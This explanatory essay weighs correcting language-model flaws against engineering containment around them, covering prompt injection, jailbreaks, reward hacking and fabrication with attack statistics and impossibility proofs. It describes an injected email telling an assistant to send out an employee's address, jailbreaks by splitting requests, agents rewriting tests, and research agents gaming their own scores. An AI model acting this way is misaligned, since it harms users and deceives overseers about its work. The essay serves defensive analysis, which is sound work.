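# When developers should treat a model flaw as permanent and engineer around it

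## Two responses to a model flaw, and what "permanent" can mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An agent is a language model with tools that let it browse the web, edit files or send mail for a user. Some flaws come back in release after release. A developer who finds one can change the model so that the flaw occurs less often, or leave the model alone and design the product so that the flaw does little damage. Many companies do both, and how they split the effort depends largely on how long they expect the flaw to last.

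In 2025, outside security researchers told OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, about a message that could hijack an assistant that reads its user's email. It looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, but partway down it included a claim that the recipient's assistant had "full authorization" to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the attack worked in half of the tests in which a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

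OpenAI can train the model on messages like this until it nearly always ignores them. Alternatively, whoever sets up the agent can remove its ability to send anything. In *Agentic Email*, the programmer Martin Fowler (2026) describes someone who did this. Their agent can read the mailbox but has no internet connection, and it leaves draft replies in a plain text file for a person to check. A hidden instruction may still steer this agent, but the agent can't send the employee's address to anyone. Fowler concedes that this setup is far less capable than an agent with full access.

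### Correction, and how a model learns

Training the email agent to ignore the message is an example of correction, which means changing the model itself so that the flaw occurs less often. How developers make a model determines what correction can achieve.

A model consists of layers of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, which training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which has learned a lot of information but has not been trained as an assistant.

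Post-training supplies that. Developers train the base model further on chosen examples, such as well-written replies, and also use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a grader (a program or model) scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers base the score on human preferences when quality is a matter of judgement. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer directly.

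A developer who wants an agent to ignore commands in incoming mail rewards it for ignoring them in many sample emails, and hopes that the habit carries over to emails the developer didn't anticipate. This doesn't write a rule into the model, so correction lowers the failure rate but doesn't guarantee that the agent will ignore every command. Testing supports that lower rate only for inputs like the ones in the test. Training also adjusts the weights based only on the score, so when the score doesn't match the developer's intention, training favors the behavior that scores higher.

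### Containment

Fowler's acquaintance chose containment, which means leaving the flaw in the model and designing the system around it to limit the consequences. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that careful design may keep a system secure even if the language model inside it remains vulnerable.

Some containment measures are deterministic limits, meaning ordinary code or permissions that hold whatever the model outputs. In OpenAI's example, a customer-service agent can issue refunds, but a separate system caps the amount, however persuasive the customer has been. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announces a stricter, optional setting. With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's own network and an attacker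 cannot use browsing to send a secret out. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points out that the setting cannot stop injections from happening.

OpenAI lists the features that users of Lockdown Mode lose, including live web access, Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads. Researchers disagree about how to measure such losses. Earlier work mostly counted how many tasks an agent still completed, whereas *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes measuring how much autonomy the agent keeps.

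Other containment measures are themselves trained models and can err. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "probes" that inspect what an agent has just read and flag anything resembling an injected instruction. In some products it adds a classifier that blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests at release, shows that some attempts still succeeded with probes in place. In coding tests that allowed an attacker 200 attempts per scenario, probes cut the share of successful attempts against the older Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%.

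Filters also stop legitimate requests, which is one form of over-refusal. Anthropic launched Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Tightening a filter against attackers tends to block more legitimate requests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes a temporarily wider safety margin against misuse while the company works on its classifiers' false alarms.

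Although a learned filter sits outside the model like a spending cap, it only reduces the chance of failure, as training does. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* therefore groups training and detection together as defences that cannot give a deterministic guarantee. Requests for human confirmation are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains that ChatGPT often asks before it sends an email. Code can enforce the pause, but the protection depends on how carefully the user checks the request before approving it.

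Because a filter is outside the model, a company can lift it for one customer and keep it for another, which is much harder to do with a habit trained into the weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

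### Declining to deploy

A team can also decide not to use the model for that purpose. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution.

Non-deployment can be temporary. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Anthropic already had these classifiers as a form of containment, but found them below the standard that more capable models require.

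### Four flaws, two of them with an opponent

A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a false statement that a model makes confidently. For example, a user asks when a little-known composer died, and the model gives an exact but wrong date instead of abstaining, or saying that it does not know. Newer models do not always fabricate less. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but also slightly more prone to fabricate facts. Both can happen if a model abstains less often.

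Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's grader without doing what the task's author wanted. For example, a programmer asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent rewrites the test. Reward hacking is sometimes hard to tell from ingenuity. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* quotes Anthropic on a customer-service exercise in which the model got around a rule against modifications to help a customer. Anthropic praised this as creative problem solving but said that in other contexts it could count as reward hacking. The behaviour stopped once the rule's wording made clear that it covered every way of making a modification.

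The flaw in the email example is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if its user had given it. In a jailbreak, the user finds an input that gets the model to give help it should refuse. For example, a user who is refused instructions for making a poison might try again with a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps still sometimes works, though such attacks have become more difficult.

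A model can fabricate without an opponent trying to make it do so, and its fabrication rate is much like a machine's defect rate. If a model fabricates on one in a hundred questions from a fair sample, its developer can expect about the same rate in use, as long as people keep asking similar questions. Reward hacking doesn't need an opponent either, but it is less like a machine defect. During reinforcement learning, the model produces enormous numbers of outputs and the algorithm strengthens whichever ones score well, so long training tends to expose a loophole in the grader even though nobody was looking for it.

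Prompt injection and jailbreak attackers search for inputs that make a model fail, so the inputs they use are not a fair sample. An adaptive attacker adjusts to how the system behaves and keeps whatever works, so a model can do well against a fixed list of known attacks and fail against the next one. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, means little without the number of attempts allowed. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 in its extended-thinking mode, without added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. Those successes were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios, and that share, roughly one in three, matters more when an attacker needs to get in only once.

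Anthropic describes this test as deliberately permissive, since real attackers seldom know the exact system they face and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is fair, but an attacker can also reach many agents at once, because a single public web page with a hidden instruction can compromise any vulnerable agent that reads it.

### Four senses of "permanent"

When engineers call a flaw permanent, they may mean any of four things.

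1. No model of any design could be free of it. Impossibility theorems are attempts to establish this.
2. No model of the present architecture can be free of it, though some other design might be. David C's case about prompt injection is of this kind: current language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data.
3. Developers cannot make it rare enough for the intended use at a cost they would accept.
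4. Nobody can fix it before the product ships.

People easily confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. A proof that no model can be completely free of a flaw doesn't rule out training that makes the flaw rare enough to be acceptable. A flaw may also be removable in principle but too expensive to remove. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human agent would, but adds that relying on this is "not always feasible or cost-effective". How rare a flaw must be also depends on the use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. The same rate might be acceptable in a tool for drafting party invitations.

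The claims also differ in how long they hold, since a new training method can make a claim about cost outdated but cannot overturn a valid theorem. OpenAI has set a condition for ending one of its own measures, the "Elevated Risk" label on certain network features of its products. It says it will remove each label once security advances have made that feature safe enough for general use.

Anthropic's browser tests show a flaw that was permanent for one product's release but not for models in general. The company placed attacks by professional red-teamers (people it asks to break its systems) in 129 web environments and allowed ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in its extended-thinking mode. Anthropic was already offering that model in June 2026, before it had fixed the flaw, so users had to rely on containment. With probes and the action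 classifier switched on, the rate was 0.08%. Opus 5, released on 24 July, had a rate of 3.70% on the same test without safeguards.

General capability does not seem to explain the drop. Attempts succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates as at least as capable overall as Opus 5, but only 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. A developer who had taken the 31.5% rate to be a property of language models in general would have been proved wrong within weeks.

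Without safeguards, Opus 5 still failed at least once in 11 of the 129 environments. With safeguards on, no attack succeeded, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on that result, which reflects the model and its filters together. The tests therefore don't show whether any model could be entirely free of the flaw.

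## How teams judge whether training can make a flaw rare enough

A team first has to work out how rare the flaw needs to be, and it can get a rough answer by estimating the average monthly loss. Call each occasion on which the flaw could appear an exposure, such as an email with a hidden instruction in it. The average monthly loss is the number of exposures in a month (n) times the failure rate, or the chance that the model fails on one exposure (p), times the average loss from one failure (L). If an email agent reads 1,000 such emails a month, obeys the hidden instruction in one of every 200, and each mistake costs $300 to fix, the flaw costs about $1,500 a month.

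That is usually enough for fabrication. Attackers can try again, so prompt injection and jailbreaks need a fourth quantity: k, the number of attempts on one target. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2%, ten attempts give the attacker an 18% chance and a hundred attempts give 87%.

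### Why repeated attempts are not independent

This formula can be far off, as a test of Claude Opus 4.5 shows. Gray Swan tested the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and has since replaced several times, with attacks that had already worked against several models in a public contest. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The formula, which treats attempts as independent, predicts 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred.

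The formula overshoots because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are very hard, and every attempt on a scenario faces the same difficulty. If 50 attempts on a scenario have failed, it is probably one of the hard ones, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the first one seemed to be. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. This crude model fits the reported figures well.

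| Attempts | Independent attempts | Two kinds of target | Reported for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of a successful jailbreak as varying continuously from one harmful request to the next. It uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds is then roughly 1 − C × N^(−α), where C and α are constants estimated from a smaller test. A low α means that many requests almost never work, so the share rises slowly as N grows.

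Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also compared two ways of attacking GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. One did worse on the first attempt but overtook the other by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can reverse when attacks are repeated.

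Extrapolating beyond the tested range is risky. In the two-group illustration, a thousand attempts on Opus 4.5 would still break only 63% of targets. Under Feng and colleagues' law, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the unbroken share by the same factor, and applying the factor seen between 10 and 100 attempts gives about 79% at a thousand. Three published figures are too few to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

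It also helps to know whether the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. In Anthropic's computer-use tests of Opus 5, without added safeguards and with extended thinking on, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random, they would have fallen in about nine scenarios. A weakness concentrated in one scenario is probably easier to fix than one spread across many, because the team knows where to look.

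Dependence between attempts can favour the attacker too. Against an adaptive attacker, whose later attempts improve, the formula may understate the danger.

### A break-even calculation

A hypothetical company buys its model from a developer and can either wait for a better-trained version or build containment now. Its agent receives 10,000 hostile messages a month and obeys 1% of them, and each failure costs $500. The company expects the developer's training to halve the failure rate every three months. These invented numbers illustrate what the choice depends on.

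At the start, failures cost $50,000 a month. If the rate falls smoothly, the year's losses equal about 4.06 months at the starting rate:

$50,000 × (3 / ln 2) × (1 − 1/16) ≈ $203,000

That corresponds to about 406 failures. Containment costs $100,000 to build and $20,000 a month to run, or $340,000 for the year. Waiting is cheaper even if containment prevents every loss.

If each failure costs $5,000 instead, waiting costs about $2.03 million while containment still costs $340,000, so the company should build the containment. The two options cost the same when a failure costs about $838.

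The choice also depends on how fast the failure rate falls. If each failure costs $500, containment is cheaper than waiting when the rate takes more than about six and a half months to halve. If the rate doesn't fall at all, waiting costs $600,000.

The time horizon also matters. In the original example, monthly losses drop below containment's $20,000 running cost after about four months, so a company that had already built containment would then have a financial reason to switch it off. If each failure costs $5,000, losses are still about $31,000 a month at the end of the year, so containment is still worth its running cost.

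### When an average misleads

Averages work well when failures are frequent and small. Suppose, though, that an agent controls a large company's payments and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The average loss is $100,000 a year, well below the $340,000 price of containment in the previous example. Almost every year would pass without a loss, but one bad year could bankrupt the company and leave its customers and creditors to absorb much of the loss. For such failures, it makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable probability first, then compare costs only among the options that meet it.

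Showing that a model meets such a limit is hard. If a model doesn't fail in N independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, all similar to what the model will meet in use. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser environments with safeguards on, but by the same rule it could still fail in up to about 2.3% of similar environments.

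Teams have good reason to use deterministic limits against catastrophic failures, because they don't need to estimate how often the model will try to exceed them. Engineers can review the code that caps a payment, for example, although that code may have bugs.

### Fixed tests and live attackers

In the break-even example, the company can count its hostile messages and estimate what a failure costs, but it has to guess how fast the failure rate will fall. The obvious evidence for that guess is the trend in successive models' scores on the same test.

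Such a trend stops being informative once scores approach the maximum, because a near-perfect score can mean either that the flaw has almost gone or that the test has become too easy. By July 2026 Anthropic had retired the Gray Swan benchmark used on Opus 4.5, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The replacement, also built with Gray Swan, has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5 on the new test, so the flaw was still present but still becoming rarer.

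Fixed tests can also make new models look more robust than they are. The attacks in these tests usually come from contests against older models, and a developer may have trained on similar attacks since. Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them, so teams give more weight to tests that include adaptive attackers.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest of this kind. Across 41 scenarios, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all cases, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so the participants showed no sign of running out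 of attacks that worked.

Contest participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so in that respect their task was easier than a real attack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. They did not study attacks that build up over several turns.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the kind of work the model does. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. A company whose agent clicks through websites would learn little from the coding result.

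### Other developers and more capable models

If every developer has tried to fix a flaw and their models still fail at similarly high rates, the cause may be something the models share. Failure rates that vary widely between developers suggest that training makes a large difference.

Models differ widely in how often prompt injection succeeds against them. On the replacement benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against Luna, another GPT-5.6 model. These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. However, Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and rival models through public services that may have included some, a difference that would not have favoured Claude. A twentyfold gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that all language models are about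 equally vulnerable, although it doesn't show that any developer can get the rate to zero. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the work needed to jailbreak a system also varies widely between developers.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives little support for the hope that the next, more capable model will bring the improvement by itself. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks in an earlier public contest. The R² was 0.097, so a straight line relating the two accounts for less than 10% of the variation in resistance.

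In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) notes that more capable models tended to be slightly more resistant. He attributes the large improvements mainly to companies' targeted efforts, such as adding classifiers around the model and training it further for robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives examples from the same contest. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates, and GPT-4.5, though much larger than GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack.

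These three accounts rest on the same contest data, so they aren't independent. The later contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe is a separate check, and it also showed only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the more capable models but had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Capability may still help when a developer also trains for resistance, since a comparison across companies doesn't separate the effects of capability and training. But a company that expects its failure rate to halve every three months needs evidence that the model's developer is working on that particular flaw.

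### Flaws that a grader can score

Developers can train against a flaw most easily when they can detect it automatically. Graders for prompt injection give different results, even though a program can check whether the agent sent the forbidden email. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers 19 models, graded attacked agents in two ways. A language model judged 19.6% of runs compromised, while a set of fixed checks counted 15.4%. A team that switched from the model to the fixed checks between releases could mistake the difference for progress.

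Once a flaw has a usable score, developers can now largely automate the search for a fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models with roughly two to seven billion weights. The failures included prompt injection, jailbreaks, reward hacking and a narrow form of fabrication, in which a model makes claims that a supplied source does not support.

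For each failure, five agents worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. The program also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

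For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks mattered because training against only one did not produce gains that generalised.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 researchers with AI safety experience. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and each agent score was the best of about 150.

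In another trial, agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples.

These results make correction look promising for flaws that a benchmark captures, but even a large reduction may not be enough. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The jailbreak benchmarks used three prepared kinds of attack, and the open-ended audits of the small models lasted at most five turns, so neither tested the models against a determined attacker working for weeks. Chen and colleagues also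 did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally undergo.

The researchers caught the agents gaming their own scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method that might score higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but automated correction needs protection against reward hacking too.

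The approach doesn't work when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Other failures are hard to recognise even when someone is looking at them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that a model is safe. If the measured rate of such a flaw falls, the failures may only have become harder to spot. A team then has little basis for predicting that training will make them rare, and more reason to use containment that doesn't depend on recognising each failure.

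### What a lower failure rate costs in usefulness

A model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers, so a lower failure rate means little unless developers also measure how much help was lost. Anthropic gives coding agents 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones, many of them sensitive security work, and runs each ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests and succeeded on the legitimate ones 91.6% of the time. Opus 5 refused 89.0% of the malicious requests and succeeded on the legitimate ones 99.8% of the time.

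Which model is better depends heavily on who sends the requests. Suppose a security firm's staff make 10,000 legitimate requests like these for every 100 malicious ones. Sonnet 5 would stop about three more malicious requests than Opus 5 but fail on over 800 more legitimate ones. The firm would prefer Sonnet 5 on this basis only if it thought those three requests were very dangerous.

Safety and usefulness can improve together. In an earlier version of this test, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 extra instructions and a reminder to check whether files were malicious. Refusals of malicious requests rose from 77.8% to 97.4%, and success on legitimate requests rose from 93.1% to 96.5%. But on three of the seven failures for which Chen and colleagues collected human ideas, no idea both improved the safety score and passed the capability checks.

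Those checks covered only three kinds of ability, so a team also needs to try a retrained model on its own everyday work. In a break-even calculation, the team counts legitimate tasks that the retrained model refuses or does badly as losses from correction, and features that a restricted agent loses as losses from containment.

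## What impossibility proofs show about fabrication, jailbreaks and reward hacking

If nobody could ever remove a flaw, a team would not need to estimate how fast training reduces it. Researchers have published impossibility proofs about fabrication, jailbreaks and reward hacking, but each proof rests on assumptions, and developers can often build a system that falls outside them. David C's argument about prompt injection concerns the design of current models and is not an impossibility theorem.

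### Facts that appear only once

In 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). No rule connects a person's name to a birthday, so a model that hasn't read the date can only guess.

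Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts such as 17 < 252,395, which a model can get right by learning arithmetic even if nobody has written that inequality down before. They prove a minimum rate of fabrication for arbitrary facts.

The proof uses a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample misses. Suppose a biologist traps 100 insects, and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once. The chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training set are about people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of new statements from the same sources would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training set.

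Kalai and Vempala then consider a calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often things occur in the text it learned from. Such a model produces unfamiliar birthday statements about as often as its sources would. But it can't tell which unfamiliar statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of those it produces are false. For at least 99% of training sets:

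fabrication rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here M is the share of training statements that appear exactly once, and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and there are far more possible falsehoods than facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is posts about who ate what, where and when. If half of these posts appear only once, a calibrated model fabricates about half of the ones it produces.

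The proof assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that no unseen statement is much likelier to be true than the others. It doesn't cover systematic facts. It also gives little reason to expect invented book and article titles, since most real titles appear many times in training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that those fabrications have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. They also warn against concluding that fabrication is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it by making the model less calibrated.

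*Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework has no notion of truth beyond the training source. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia fabricates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. Kalai and Vempala had already written in their paper that they equated facts with what the source can produce to simplify the notation, and that they could drop the assumption without changing the results.

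### How abstention escapes the bound

Kalai and Vempala's model never receives a question, and it has no way to abstain. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to both cases by relating fabrication to a simpler task, which is deciding whether a given answer is valid. They imagine a test made up half of valid answers and half of randomly chosen errors. The language model serves as the classifier: an answer counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. For any base model trained on error-free text:

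generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

If a model can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it misclassifies nearly half the test, and its generation error under the formula is close to 100%. The ratio of valid to wrong answers barely changes this result, because each birthday question has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones.

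The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model gives any answer it rates above the threshold with how often those answers appear in the training text. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its score by rescaling its probabilities.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

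error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and E is the number of wrong answers per question. For birthdays, with s at 20%, E at 364 and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is 18.9% with a billion training examples and 7.7% with a million. With 100,000, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum. The often-quoted minimum of 20% therefore assumes a very large training set.

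For a model that always answers, a more direct calculation also gives an error rate close to 20%. If the questions resemble those in training, about a fifth concern people whose birthdays the model hasn't seen. Each guess about them has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the model errs on about 19.9% of all questions, plus any mistakes about people whose birthdays it has seen.

Now suppose a second model gives the right date for everyone whose birthday it has seen and says "I don't know" about everyone else. It makes no errors, and the theorem still holds. The training text always gave a date, but this model abstains on 20% of questions, so δ is 20%, which cancels the 20% from s. The model avoids fabrication by departing from its training text, and post-training can encourage that.

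Abstention leaves a fifth of the questions unanswered, though, so a user who needs those birthdays has to find them elsewhere. A search tool can help, but Kalai and colleagues note that when a search fails, most benchmarks still reward guessing over admitting ignorance, so they want to change the scoring.

One proven limit applies to trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and choose each word using only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases. It therefore makes the same prediction for both, though one should end with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", so its error rate across the two sentences is at least one half. No amount of training could have fixed this. The theorem remains true, but it stopped mattering once developers adopted designs that use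 more of the sentence.

### An argument about every possible model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim more broadly in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model a computer can run will fabricate, whatever its design or training data. They count an answer as fabricated if it differs from the one correct answer that a "ground truth" function assigns to the question.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century. List every model in a given class, at every stage of its training, and list every possible question. Then choose f so that its answer to the first question differs from the first model's, its answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

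| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ground truth f | no | yes | no |

Every model in the list is wrong at least once, because the correct answers are defined by f(sᵢ) = Δ(hᵢ(sᵢ)), where hᵢ is the i-th model, sᵢ is the i-th question and Δ is any rule that changes an answer into a different one. A single model counts as a list of one, so the argument applies to any model that a computer can run.

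This argument is a weak guide to real products because f is chosen after the models are. A pocket calculator also "fabricates" in this sense, because it gives 11 for 3 + 8 while some function f gives 12. The theorem shows that no model is right in every conceivable world, but a model could still be right about everything people ask in this one.

Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they name real tasks that current models are bound to fail at. One is to list every string of length n made from two characters. At n = 50 there are more than a quadrillion strings, so a model whose running time grows only moderately with n can't list them all. A person couldn't either, and a model can decline to try.

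Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers is an exception, because it never fabricates. They also write that their theorem does not apply to models that get information about f from outside their training examples, such as from a database or a calculator. They recommend such aids and human control for safety-critical decisions, which supports containment. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Because this system never fabricates, they conclude that fabrication is inevitable only for base models.

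Xu and colleagues anticipated the objection that a single wrong answer would be negligible, so they proved a second theorem. In it, f, the function that gives the correct answers, differs from the answers of several models at once, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that theorem and prove a slightly stronger version. They object that infinitely many questions can still be very rare. Suppose half of all questions people ask are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, an eighth are three, and so on. Infinitely many possible questions are longer than 20 characters, but together they would make up only about one in a million of the questions people ask, so a model that got only those wrong would hardly ever fail.

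Suzuki and colleagues prove that suitable training can bring the probability of fabrication arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They therefore attribute frequent fabrication in a real model to its data or algorithm, not to the diagonal argument. Their theorem doesn't show that a developer could obtain enough data, so, like the impossibility theorem, it doesn't predict how real models will behave. Xu and colleagues list the lack of a probabilistic view among their paper's limitations.

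### Jailbreaks and the length of the prompt

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests usually still has some small tendency to comply. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, represent this tendency as a mixture of two components, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good components, and α is the weight of the bad one. Training reduces α. A prompt can raise the bad component's influence again, because the model continues a text in the style that best explains what it has read so far. After a prompt, the odds in favour of the bad component are:

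α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

An attacker therefore wants text that the bad component would be much more likely to produce than the good one. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence of such text raises the natural logarithm of this ratio by more than some fixed amount β, on average. They prove that a successful prompt then exists with a length, in sentences, of:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

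Success here means that the model's average behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to +1, comes within ε of the bad component's level.

The prompt length an attacker needs depends on the weight α only through its logarithm, so even a very large cut in α adds little protection. At α = 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6. If training cuts α a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the term only doubles, to 9.2. With β at 1 and ε at 0.1, the whole prompt grows from about 8.3 sentences to 12.9, and an attacker can easily write the extra five.

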